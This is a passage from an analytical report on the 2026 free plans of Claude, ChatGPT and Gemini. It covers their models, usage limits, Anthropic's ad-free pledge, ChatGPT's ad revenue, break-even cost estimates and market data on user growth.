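Google ended this arrangement in October. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that from 9 October people without a subscription would have only Flash-Lite, losing 3.6 Flash and anything newer. The Flash-Lite version is 3.5 in the article's text but 3.1 in its summary. AI Plus subscribers kept Flash but lost the Pro models.

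When the change arrived, free Gemini users could no longer choose a model and had only "Auto", according to Li (2026), in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*. Everyone could choose how much effort the model should make, but Mehta noted that higher effort would use up the allowance faster.

Google's plan page from early December, *Get more out of Gemini*, lists "Auto model selection" for free users without naming the model. Access to Gemini 4 Hydrogen starts with AI Plus, at $4.99 a month. An undated version of the page offers free users "Access to our Flash-Lite model", so Auto most likely means Flash-Lite. It is unclear whether prompts to Auto are exempt from the allowance, as Flash-Lite prompts were in May.

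A free Gemini user could therefore do more kinds of work in December than in February, including making files and using skills, but with a lower-tier model. Someone who had relied on Gemini Pro for occasional hard problems was worse off.

### Claude keeps the middle model

Anthropic added memory, which ChatGPT already had, to Claude's free plan on 2 March. On 16 September it gave users on every plan tools for creating and editing designs, slides and documents inside a conversation.

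The free default stayed within the Sonnet line throughout. Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 on 30 June, and Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September.

Anthropic's pricing page on 30 November listed web search, file creation, code execution, memory and connectors under Free, but didn't name the free model. Willison identified Sonnet 5.5 as the free model on its launch day, and Anthropic's release notes list no newer Sonnet up to mid-November. Sonnet 5.5 was therefore very likely still the default for free users in December, though neither source confirms this.

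Anthropic's strongest general models, the Fable line, are for paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on them. Pro subscribers normally have to buy usage credits on top of their $20 a month. The ordinary allowance of many paying users therefore excludes these models, as the free plan does.

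### The plans in December

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | Sonnet 5.5, very likely | GPT-6 Luna, probably | "Auto", most likely Flash-Lite |
| After the limit | Wait for the reset or subscribe | No fallback needed for text; wait to use limited tools | No stronger model to fall back from |
| Message limit | Five-hour and weekly allowances, no published number | None for everyday text | Five-hour and weekly allowances, no published number |
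| Reasoning mode | Extended thinking | Think button | Choice of effort level |
| File and app tools | File creation, connectors, slides, documents and designs | File uploads, data analysis, plugins, Office add-ins | File creation, Deep Research, Canvas, skills |
| Memory | Yes | Yes, more limited than on paid plans | Yes, including import from other assistants |
| Advertising | None on the plan page | In some countries | None on the plan page |

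Several of these tools share a name or purpose but differ in what they can do. For example, a connector that can only read a calendar is less useful than one that can change it. The plan pages rarely give that much detail, so the table is more reliable on whether a company offers a kind of tool than on how much a free user can do with it.

### A stronger model or more messages

By the autumn, Anthropic was giving free users a stronger model but limiting how much they could use it, while OpenAI was giving them a smaller model with no limit on text.

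A student who asks 60 short questions while revising for an exam would probably be better off with ChatGPT. A small model can handle most of the questions because their answers are well known. On Claude, 60 questions would exceed even the highest press estimate for one session, and an interruption of several hours could ruin an afternoon of revision.

Someone with a single hard problem, such as finding the error in a complicated budget, has more reason to choose Claude, because one answer that finds the error is more useful than a hundred that miss it. The user still has to solve the problem before the allowance runs out, which is harder with a long document attached.

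ChatGPT's advantage is much smaller for work with files, because OpenAI limits uploads and data analysis separately from text. A person who wants several spreadsheets in one sitting could reach a limit on either service. The two companies don't publish comparable figures, so it's impossible to tell from the plan terms which limit the person would reach first.

Users who reach Claude's limit see a notice and have to stop. The limits of the other plan's small model are harder to notice, because a wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one. Users who don't know that a stronger model would have done better may never realize that the free plan held them back.

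A person can have both accounts, using ChatGPT for quick questions and saving Claude's allowance for harder ones. This avoids much of the trade-off at no cost, but it is better suited to people who know how the models differ than to those who just want one assistant.

### Willison's comparison

On 28 September Willison wrote that Anthropic had "a much more capable free offering" than OpenAI, because Claude's free plan offered Sonnet 5.5 while ChatGPT's offered GPT-5.6 Luna. He tried one programming request on Claude's free plan but didn't report trying it on ChatGPT's, and his comparison left out usage limits.

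It is convincing as a judgement about the models. Sonnet 5.5 had just come second on a leading index, while Luna was the smallest model in a family that OpenAI had already begun to replace. But most people may not have got more out of free Claude, because many of their questions would not have needed the stronger model.

OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to free ChatGPT ten days later, which made half of the comparison out of date. Free users got a newer model and interactive answers, while the unlimited text and the separate tool limits did not change. The update probably narrowed Claude's lead without removing it. OpenAI kept the larger GPT-6 Sol for subscribers, and Willison treated GPT-6 Luna as a rival to Anthropic's small model and hoped the upcoming Haiku 5.5 would match its price. A direct test of the two free plans after 8 October would be better evidence than the names the companies give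 their models.

### Did rivals respond to Anthropic?

OpenAI and Google made several changes soon after actions by Anthropic. The timing alone could make them look like responses, so the table lists each change with the available evidence about its cause.

| Rival's change | Closest earlier change to free Claude | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | Sonnet 4.6, two days before | Far too soon for Google to have developed a model in response |
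| Gemini imports memories and chats from other assistants, 26 March | Memory, 24 days before | Google wanted users to switch, but named no rival |
| Gemini creates files for free users, April | File creation, up to 11 weeks before | Similar feature; no stated link |
| Unlimited text on ChatGPT, announced 6 August | Sonnet 5, 37 days before | No stated link |
| GPT-6 Luna on free ChatGPT, 8 October | Sonnet 5.5, ten days before | OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex on 22 September |
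| Free Gemini loses its stronger models, 9 October | Sonnet 5.5, 11 days before | A cut, so an unlikely way to compete with a better free model |

Google's import tool is the clearest sign of competition for users. It let people import the information another assistant had saved about them, along with their full chat history, which made switching easier. But ChatGPT had far more users than Claude, so Anthropic was not necessarily the main target.

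File creation is the most plausible case of a rival following Anthropic's lead. Google could have seen the feature on free Claude and decided that Gemini needed it too. But Google could equally have been working on it for months, because Anthropic had offered it to subscribers since the previous September and Google already had document, spreadsheet and slideshow programs to connect it to.

There is better evidence for the cause of Google's May fixes to its usage limits, which Woodward publicly attributed to complaints from Gemini users. OpenAI's release notes from February to October don't cite Anthropic as a reason for any change to the free plan. Companies rarely credit a competitor in such notes, though, so this doesn't rule out a response to Anthropic.

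The most direct reference to a rival is the line "No ads in sight" in Anthropic's 11 February announcement, which was clearly a comment on ChatGPT's new ad test. But Anthropic's pricing page already listed file creation as free before that test started, so the test may have had more influence on how Anthropic presented the change than on the change itself.

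## Company statements and cost calculations: why offer it free

Anthropic pays for Claude's free plan with money from subscribers and businesses, while OpenAI has sold ads on ChatGPT's free plan since 9 February 2026. Refusing ads costs Anthropic little for now, because it has a small free audience and a large business income. At Sonnet 4.6's API prices, a free user who has one 20-turn chat a week costs just under two dollars a month. ChatGPT's ads were earning about 17 cents a month per user before the holiday season, far too little to cover that cost.

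### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic promised on 4 February that Claude would stay ad-free, a week before it opened file creation and the other tools to free users. *Claude is a space to think* ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, product placements users hadn't asked for, and any advertiser influence on Claude's answers.

It mainly argues that ads change an assistant's incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. People expect a search page to mix paid and unpaid results, but in a conversation they may be unable to tell whether a recommendation has a commercial motive.

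Anthropic objected even to ads that appear outside the answers. A company that sells ad space earns more when people spend longer in its app, though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic also expected ads to spread once a company's revenue targets depended on them. It conceded that opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies could reasonably choose differently.

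Anthropic also wrote that it was investing in its smaller models so that its free offering "remains at the frontier of intelligence". Thirteen days later, it gave free users Sonnet 4.6, which was consistent with that plan.

The pledge is a policy that Anthropic can change. The company wrote that if it ever had to revisit its approach, it would be open about the reasons.

Anthropic promoted the pledge with a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign aimed at OpenAI, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In one commercial, a man asks for help getting fitter, and the actor playing the assistant interrupts the advice to sell him insoles that will make him look taller. Anthropic's announcement on 11 February, three days after the Super Bowl, included the line "No ads in sight", which echoed the end of the pledge.

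### OpenAI's reply and the start of the ad test

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the commercials on X. He called them funny but dishonest, because OpenAI's rules forbade ads inside answers. He also accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people, and wrote that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States.

OpenAI had been making the argument about access for weeks. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at Davos in January that OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026).

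According to the Indian trade site Storyboard18, Altman called ads within AI responses "dystopian" in May 2024 and described advertising as a "last resort". OpenAI has since introduced ads in ChatGPT, though they appear outside its answers and so are not exactly what he had criticised. Altman attributed the change to the cost of running AI for people who prefer not to pay.

ChatGPT's ad test began on 9 February, though press reports of 11 and 12 February disagreed on whether it had started. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the start that day, and the company's help page on ads gives the same date. That evening, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026) reported that ads were appearing. The confusion probably arose because OpenAI had announced its plans on 16 January and most users saw no ads in the first weeks.

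The test covered logged-in American adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI matched each ad to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier ads they had responded to. It promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and hide conversations from advertisers. It also barred ads near the topics of health, mental health and politics. Under that rule, the user with the sleeping problem in Anthropic's example shouldn't see an ad.

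ChatGPT's free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. This is good evidence that the ads help pay for usage, as OpenAI says. Claude's free users could not get a higher usage limit by accepting ads.

### What a company gains from free users

Most free software, such as a photo editor, costs almost nothing to provide to an extra user once it is built, so a company can make a profit even if very few people pay. An AI assistant, however, needs computing power for every answer, so the free users who use it most also cost the company the most.

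Anthropic benefits most directly when people try the free plan and then subscribe. Others may stay because they are used to Claude and have stored memories, skills and connections to other services there. Moving these to a rival takes effort, though less since Google began letting people import their memories and chats into Gemini.

Free users' chats can also become training data. Anthropic doesn't publish what this data is worth. Subscribers provide the same kind of data, so the free plan adds volume and perhaps a wider range of everyday requests.

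People who like a free product may recommend it. In *Do Your Online Friends Make You Pay?* (2015), Bapna and Umyarov gave premium subscriptions to randomly chosen users of the music site Last.fm to test the effect on their friends. Having a friend with a premium subscription raised a person's odds of buying one by more than 60%.

That is a large relative increase, but from a small base. If one user in a hundred would have paid anyway, the share rises to about 1.6 in a hundred. Last.fm was also a social network where friends could see each other's activity, while people mostly use Claude alone.

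Free users may be most valuable to Anthropic when they recommend Claude at work. More than 80% of the company's revenue comes from business customers, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. An accountant who makes a good spreadsheet with free Claude and then persuades an employer to buy Claude could bring in far more than the $20 a month that Pro costs. Anthropic would record that sale as business revenue, so counting only upgrades to Pro understates what the free plan earns.

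A generous free plan can also reduce sales. In *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials*, Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2023) studied a software company that randomly gave new users trials of 7, 14 or 30 days. The shortest trial produced the most subscribers on average. People with longer trials often stopped using the software well before the trial ended, and those who stopped early were less likely to buy.

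Claude's free plan never expires, so the result applies only loosely. But it does suggest that a company can gain by letting people try the full product and then stopping them while they are still interested. Claude's five-hour limit works similarly. A free user who reaches it halfway through a spreadsheet knows what the tool can do and has an immediate reason to pay.

### How many users would have to subscribe

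A simple calculation shows how many people must pay for a free plan to support itself. Let c be the monthly cost of a free user, and m the money left from a subscriber's monthly fee after the company has paid for that subscriber's own usage. The plan breaks even when the subscribers' surplus equals the free users' cost:

share who must pay = c / (m + c)

Suppose a free user costs $1.90 a month and a subscriber brings in $10 a month after costs. About 160 of every 1,000 users must then subscribe to cover the cost of the free users, since 160 subscribers bring in $1,600 and the other 840 users cost $1,596.

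API prices give a rough upper limit for c, because Anthropic aims to charge developers more than the computing costs. At those prices, a 20-turn chat with Sonnet 4.6 costs about 47 cents and a five-turn chat about 5 cents. The table applies these figures to different kinds of user. Its last column gives the number of ads a company would have to show each month to cover the cost at $60 per thousand views, the starting price PPC Land reported for ChatGPT ads.

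| Monthly use | Cost at API prices | Share who must pay if a subscriber leaves $20 | Share who must pay if a subscriber leaves $10 | Ad views to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight chats of five turns | $0.41 | 2% | 4% | 7 |
| Four chats of 20 turns, with a 90% discount on reread text | $0.68 | 3% | 6% | 11 |
| Four chats of 20 turns | $1.90 | 9% | 16% | 32 |
| Twenty chats of 20 turns | $9.48 | 32% | 49% | 158 |

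The $20 column is too optimistic because it leaves out the cost of serving subscribers, and those who pay for a year in advance bring in only $16.67 a month. The $10 column is based on a guess that half the fee covers the subscriber's own usage. Subscribers who use up their allowance every week could cost more than they pay.

The shares refer to people paying at any one time. If subscribers usually cancel after a few months, a larger share of users must subscribe at some point to keep the number of subscribers steady.

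The choice of model affects cost as much as the amount of use does. Haiku 4.5 costs a third as much per token as Sonnet, so the weekly user in the third row would cost 63 cents instead of $1.90. With Haiku as the free default instead of Sonnet, Anthropic could have offered roughly three times as many messages for the same money.

Figures for OpenAI give a rough check on these costs. DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing in 2025. Business Recorder's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had nearly one billion users in February 2026. Dividing the spending by the number of users gives about 75 cents per user a month. The real cost of a free user was probably lower, because the $9 billion also covered subscribers, developers and the training of new models.

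The average free user is therefore more likely to fit the first two rows than the last two. Claude's free users could still cost more than ChatGPT's, particularly if they create files, which takes more computing than a short chat.

In the first two rows, between 2% and 6% of users would have to pay. Business Recorder reports that only a small percentage of ChatGPT's users have a subscription. Anthropic doesn't publish the share for Claude, its computing costs, or the average use of free accounts. Individual subscriptions could plausibly cover the free plan, but there isn't enough data available to tell whether they do.

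### The cost of the February changes

Some free use became more expensive in February because Sonnet 4.6 tended to write more than Sonnet 4.5 and the new tools use more tokens than ordinary chat. The usage limit restricted the increase. There is no sign that Anthropic raised the limit, so the extra cost came mainly from people who had rarely reached it before and now did.

Anthropic also risked losing subscribers who had paid mainly for the tools. For example, if 40 of 1,000 users pay $20 a month and four of them cancel because file creation and connectors are now free, Anthropic loses $80 a month in fees and the free plan costs more to run. It would need four new subscribers to replace the lost fees. Anthropic hasn't published cancellation or upgrade figures for February, so the net effect is unknown.

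### What ChatGPT's ads have earned

OpenAI reports its ad income as an annualised run rate, which extrapolates revenue from a recent period to twelve months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that the period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its company-wide figure.

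| Date in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue | Size of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | More than 600 advertisers, United States only |
| 31 August | $1 billion | Tens of thousands of advertisers, over 40 countries |
| October | No figure | More than 100,000 advertisers, 83 countries |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | No figure |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | No figure |

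eMarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* gives the March revenue, and Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026), a secondary source, gives the number of advertisers. The August figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the October ones from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Friar gave the last two revenue figures at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Shops advertise heavily around Cyber Monday, so the $2 billion figure better represents an ordinary month.

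The run rates overstate OpenAI's ad revenue for 2026. If revenue grew steadily between the reported dates and stayed at the Cyber Monday level through December, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion for the year, less than 3% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI projected. In April, OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from ads, according to The Daily Upside.

OpenAI counted more than one billion weekly users in August. A run rate of $1 billion came to less than a dollar per user a year, or about 8 cents a month. With the same number of users, $2 billion comes to about 17 cents a month and $3 billion to 25 cents. The lightest user in the break-even table costs 41 cents at API prices. By December, ads covered a good part of such a user's cost, and perhaps all of it if OpenAI's real costs were at most half the API price.

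These averages understate what OpenAI earns from people who see ads, because they include subscribers without ads and users in countries where advertising had only just started. OpenAI could also have shown many more ads. Doolpa reported in March that about 85% of Free and Go users could see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day. At $60 per thousand views, 17 cents a month corresponds to fewer than three ad views per user.

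Ads also change what an extra message is worth. Each message on free Claude adds to Anthropic's costs and earns nothing unless the user or an employer later pays, while a message on free ChatGPT also gives OpenAI another chance to show an ad. That fits OpenAI's decision in August to give free users unlimited text chats with a small, cheap model, although OpenAI didn't name advertising as the reason.

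### How users and advertisers reacted

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. In August it again described trust, relevance and overall experience as strong. It published no numbers for any of these, and because it sells ads, it has an interest in reporting good results.

ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users with ads in place, and there was no sign of a mass departure. But many of those users had seen few ads or none, so their staying doesn't show that they would accept more. People can also dislike ads and keep using a free product they find useful.

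Several days before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI replied by citing selected successes, including an online shop that made three dollars in sales for each dollar it spent. The number of advertisers then grew about fivefold by October, so a lot of businesses were at least willing to try the ads. OpenAI had asked the first brands to spend at least $200,000, but since May it had let small firms buy ads themselves.

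### Principle and self-interest

Anthropic's finances made the pledge easy to keep. In *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, eMarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. If Anthropic earned as much per user from ads as OpenAI did before the holidays, ads would bring in about $360 million a year.

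That is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report cited by Forlini, so it had a much stronger reason to try to make money from its free users.

The pledge also gave Anthropic something to advertise, since a campaign about privacy and trust is likely to appeal to business customers as well as the public. None of this makes the argument about incentives wrong, and Anthropic could believe that ads distort answers while also knowing that refusing them would cost it little revenue.

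ChatGPT's ads have shown the kind of growth Anthropic predicted, which supports that one part of its case. They spread from one country to 83 in eight months, and most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on results such as purchases. Advertisers can also track what people do after seeing an ad. In August, OpenAI wrote that it would look for "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

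Growth in advertising doesn't show that answers have become worse. By its own description of the system, OpenAI has kept its promise to keep ads separate and labelled. To test its claim that ads don't influence answers, outsiders would have to compare many answers on accounts with and without ads, especially for questions about what to buy. For example, a person who asks which laptop to get might be best off keeping the old one, but OpenAI earns more from the ad if that person buys.

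Anthropic has a conflict of interest too. It wrote in the pledge that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", but a free plan that leads to subscriptions works better for the company when people run out of messages just when they badly want more. This conflict affects how much Anthropic lets people use Claude, which they can see when they reach the limit, whereas a bias in an answer would be much harder to notice.

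Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads could cost it more in the future. WPP Media, an advertising group, forecasts that ads in generative AI will be worth $100 billion worldwide by 2030 (Axios, 2026). Doolpa cites an internal OpenAI projection of $25 billion from ads in 2029. At that rate, Anthropic would be forgoing more than $4 billion a year if its audience were still about a sixth the size of ChatGPT's. It showed no sign of dropping the pledge in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising model in the filing.

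## Market data and surveys: who used it and who paid

Claude's audience grew several times over in the first half of 2026, but the available data link little of that growth to the better free plan. About two-thirds of the February rise in app downloads came before Anthropic opened its tools to free users. The biggest jump came in March, after a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Most people who started using Claude's app also used ChatGPT.

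### Who measures the audience

Anthropic doesn't publish a regular user count, so most figures come from outside firms that each measure part of the audience. Similarweb estimates visits to websites, and its visit counts leave out phone apps. According to the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), Similarweb combines the browsing records of a panel of millions of people with public information and data that websites share.

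Appfigures, Apptopia and Sensor Tower estimate app downloads, users and spending. Comscore's chatbot ranking covers desktop computers in the United States, and Consumer Edge tracks American card payments. The visit and download figures don't separate free users from subscribers, which seriously limits their use in judging a change to the free plan.

Software vendors say Claude had 952.6 million visits in May 2026 and credit the figure to Similarweb. This is consistent with Similarweb's data as reported by the marketing firm Momentic. Its *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives 1.25 billion visits for October, 301 million more than in May, which puts May at about 950 million. These figures include repeat visits by the same person. In September, Claude's website had about 1.01 billion visits from 119 million visitors, or 8.5 visits each.

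Another widely quoted figure is that Claude's phone app had 103.9 million monthly users in May, up from 7.3 million in June 2025. SeoProfy (2026), a marketing agency's blog, attributes the figure to Similarweb. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives the same growth rate, about 1,318%, so the figure also appears to be genuine.

Similarweb's written summaries are less exact than its data. Its *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) states that Claude's visits roughly doubled in each of the two months after February. The monthly totals in Momentic's report show a rise of 111% in March but only 34% in April.

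Published "market shares" don't all measure the same thing. Statcounter gave Claude 2.3% of the market in October, against 11.7% in Similarweb's visit data. According to Momentic, Statcounter appears to count how often chatbots send people to other websites. That count could miss a person who spends an afternoon on a spreadsheet with Claude and never clicks a link to another site.

### From January to May, and since

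The table combines Similarweb's worldwide website visits with Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States. Some of the visit figures are calculated from the shares and growth rates in Momentic's report. The January calculations also use Fortune's (2026) report that Gemini had just passed two billion monthly visits.

| 2026 | January | February | March | April | May | Latest |
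|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, visits | About 200M | 290M | 614M | 824M | About 950M | 1.25B (October) |
| ChatGPT, visits | Over 5.5B | – | – | 5.5B | 5.6B | 6.05B (October) |
| Gemini, visits | Over 2B | – | – | 2.75B | 2.9B | 2.64B (October) |
| Claude, share of US daily app users | 1.5% | Nearly 4% | 10% | 13.1% | About 17% | 14.4% (August) |
| ChatGPT, share of US daily app users | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% | – | – |
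| Gemini, share of US daily app users | About 25% | 25% | About 25% | About 25% | – | 17.2% (August) |

The August shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Apptopia had added Meta AI, which took 17.7%.

Visits to Claude more than doubled in March. Comscore's count of American desktop visitors, a much smaller group, also rose that month, by 130% to 2.66 million (PPC Land, 2026). The April edition of Apptopia's monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), estimates that daily use of the app in the United States rose by 167%.

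Claude was still much smaller than its rivals. In February it was on track for about five million app downloads worldwide, according to Appfigures, whose *Locked at the Top* (2026) gives ChatGPT 51 million and Gemini 27 million. *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April* (Ariel, 2026) reports that Claude joined both of them in the worldwide top ten that month.

The companies' own counts are harder to compare because they cover different periods. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July. A monthly count is usually higher than a weekly count of the same audience because it includes people who open the app only once a month.

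### Everything else that happened in February

Several other events could have brought people to Claude in the same weeks as the two upgrades:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Claude's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | No major change to the free plan | 63,000 app downloads a day |
| Early February | Teasers for the Super Bowl commercial | 116,000 a day |
| 8 February | Super Bowl commercial | 170,000 that day; 42nd on Apple's US chart |
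| 9 February | Ad test begins in ChatGPT | 7th on the chart by about 10 February |
| 11 February | File creation and other tools become free | No separate figure |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 becomes the default | 225,000 downloads that day |
| 25 February | Two days before Anthropic loses its Pentagon contract | 6th on the chart |
| 27–28 February | Contract lost; OpenAI makes its own deal | 1st on the chart on 28 February |
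| 2 March | Memory becomes free | More than a million sign-ups a day in early March |
| 13–28 March | Double usage outside peak hours | 614 million website visits in March |

The download figures come from *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), an article for Appfigures. Daily downloads rose by 162,000 between mid-January and 17 February, and 107,000 of that increase came by the night of the Super Bowl. The remaining third came while both upgrades were new, but people were also still talking about the commercial and ChatGPT's ads.

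The upgrades' contribution could still be larger than a third. Interest in an app often fades after a commercial, and the new tools may have kept downloads from dropping. Ariel noted on 20 February that downloads had not fallen below 200,000 a day.

The app store rankings suggest the upgrades had less effect. Particle.news' *Super Bowl Ads Propel Claude Into App Store Top 10* reports that Claude had reached seventh place after 8 to 10 February, before either upgrade. Sensor Tower's data, quoted by Al Manassa, put it sixth on 25 February, so it moved up about one place in the two weeks that included both upgrades. Each place near the top takes more downloads than the one below it, so a one-place rise could hide some growth, but not a surge like the one that followed.

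That surge coincided with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. OpenAI then reached a deal with the department worth up to $200 million, according to Fortune, and some people on social media called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Claude's daily downloads that week were double those of the week before, according to Similarweb data reported by KQ2.

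A few days later, Anthropic announced that more than a million people were signing up every day, 9to5Google reported. Claude's memory feature became available on the free plan the same week. This made switching from ChatGPT more attractive, but Claude had already reached first place two days before the feature became free.

Market data firms explain the growth differently. Ariel credits the Super Bowl commercial. Apptopia, in its March brief, credits product improvements and campaigns to get people to install the app, and notes that Claude had been climbing since late January. Similarweb adds that Anthropic was increasing its spending on search ads faster than OpenAI or Google, though from a much lower level.

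Apptopia's explanation is the most favourable to the upgrades, but "product advancement" could also mean Opus 4.6, Cowork or Claude Code, which free users did not have. None of the firms tested its explanation against the others.

### What a comparison group would add

A before-and-after comparison gives the upgrade credit for everything that changed in the same period. One way to improve on it is to find a similar group that did not get the upgrade, and subtract that group's change:

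estimated effect = (change in the upgraded group) − (change in the comparison group)

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the upgrade.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) applied the method to a similar change at OpenAI, which opened ChatGPT's web search to everyone on 5 February 2025. The study compared 945 American households that had used ChatGPT without logging in, and so gained search that day, with 429 that used Gemini and had never used ChatGPT. It covered 18 weeks before the change and 25 weeks after it. ChatGPT use rose in the households that gained search relative to the Gemini households, and the study detected no overall fall in searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo.

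The design controls for anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday or growing interest in AI, but not for an event that affected only ChatGPT users.

Claude's February figures allow a rougher version of the same comparison. In the week of the Super Bowl, Claude's downloads were 211% higher than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's were down 2% and Gemini's down 12%. So Claude wasn't simply growing with the market. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the commercial, the ad-free pledge and the free tools, because all three were specific to Claude.

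Comparing countries helps a little more, because the Super Bowl is mainly an American event and the upgrades were worldwide. Apptopia found that Claude's share of daily app users roughly tripled in the United States in February and doubled worldwide. Part of the worldwide rise came from the United States, and people elsewhere could watch the commercial online. The comparison suggests that the commercial had an effect, but the upgrades may have had one too.

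A staggered release would have shown much more clearly whether the tools kept people using Claude. If Anthropic had opened them to a random half of free accounts on 11 February and to the other half four weeks later, both halves would have seen the same commercials and the same news about the Pentagon. If, for example, 50% of the first half and 47% of the second were still using Claude after three weeks, the tools would have kept about three people in every hundred.

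Even that experiment would miss people who signed up because they had heard about the free tools, since they had no account to assign to either group. Anthropic could have measured those sign-ups only by releasing and advertising the tools in some countries or cities before others, but it gave them to everyone at once.

### What happened after later upgrades

The switch to Sonnet 5 on 30 June is a useful comparison with the February launch because it didn't coincide with a Super Bowl or a new dispute with the Pentagon.

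Visits to Claude's website stayed between 947 million and 1.01 billion a month from May to September. Apptopia's September brief reports that the app's daily users in the United States fell by 7% in August, to 12.4% below their June peak. Those two figures imply a fall of about 6% in July, the first full month with Sonnet 5. App downloads in August were 57% below their March high.

Summer may explain some of this, because many students and office workers are away. Apptopia found that chatbot apps as a group lost daily users for three months in a row. Still, a better free model alone didn't produce growth close to March's.

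In October, after Sonnet 5.5 became the free model, Claude's website visits rose by 24%, the largest gain of any assistant. But Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 six days earlier and released Haiku 5.5 nine days later, so, as Momentic points out, the data can't show which release people came for. The free upgrade may have helped, especially since visits kept rising through the month instead of peaking on one day.

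### Did rivals lose users?

ChatGPT's share of visits to seven leading assistants fell from 64.5% in January to 53.7% in May as Claude and Gemini grew, though its own monthly visits stayed at about 5.5 billion. On phones, its daily users in the United States fell by 12% between January and May, according to Apptopia's June brief.

Those people didn't necessarily leave for Claude. Apptopia found that 65.8% of people who used Claude's app in May also used ChatGPT's, up from 58.3% in January. If large numbers had switched completely, that figure should have fallen. Only 3.7% of ChatGPT's app users also used Claude. Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers" from ChatGPT on phones.

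*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that people who used AI assistants had used an average of 2.8 of them. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, and the survey's sample was unusually keen on technology.

A person who keeps both apps still sees ChatGPT's ads and may still pay OpenAI. OpenAI loses only the conversations that move to Claude, and a person who reaches the usage limit on Claude's free plan has a reason to return to ChatGPT the same day.

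### Who paid

Anthropic's paying customers increased faster than its free ones. In early March, a spokesperson told eMarketer that free users had increased by more than 60% since January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026 (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*). On those figures, the ratio of subscribers to free users rose by about a quarter.

So either few subscribers cancelled when the tools became free, or new subscribers outnumbered those who cancelled. Anthropic's figures don't show how many new subscribers had started on the free plan, and many may have come for Claude Code.

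Sensor Tower estimates that 13% of Claude's users pay for a subscription, the highest rate among the major assistants, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* (2026). Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* cites OpenAI's figures for February of 50 million paying consumers among more than 900 million weekly users, which is at most 5.6%.

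If the 13% estimate is right, subscriptions could well cover a free plan with mostly light users. By the earlier break-even calculation, 2% to 6% of users would need to subscribe, or 9% to 16% if free users had a long chat every week.

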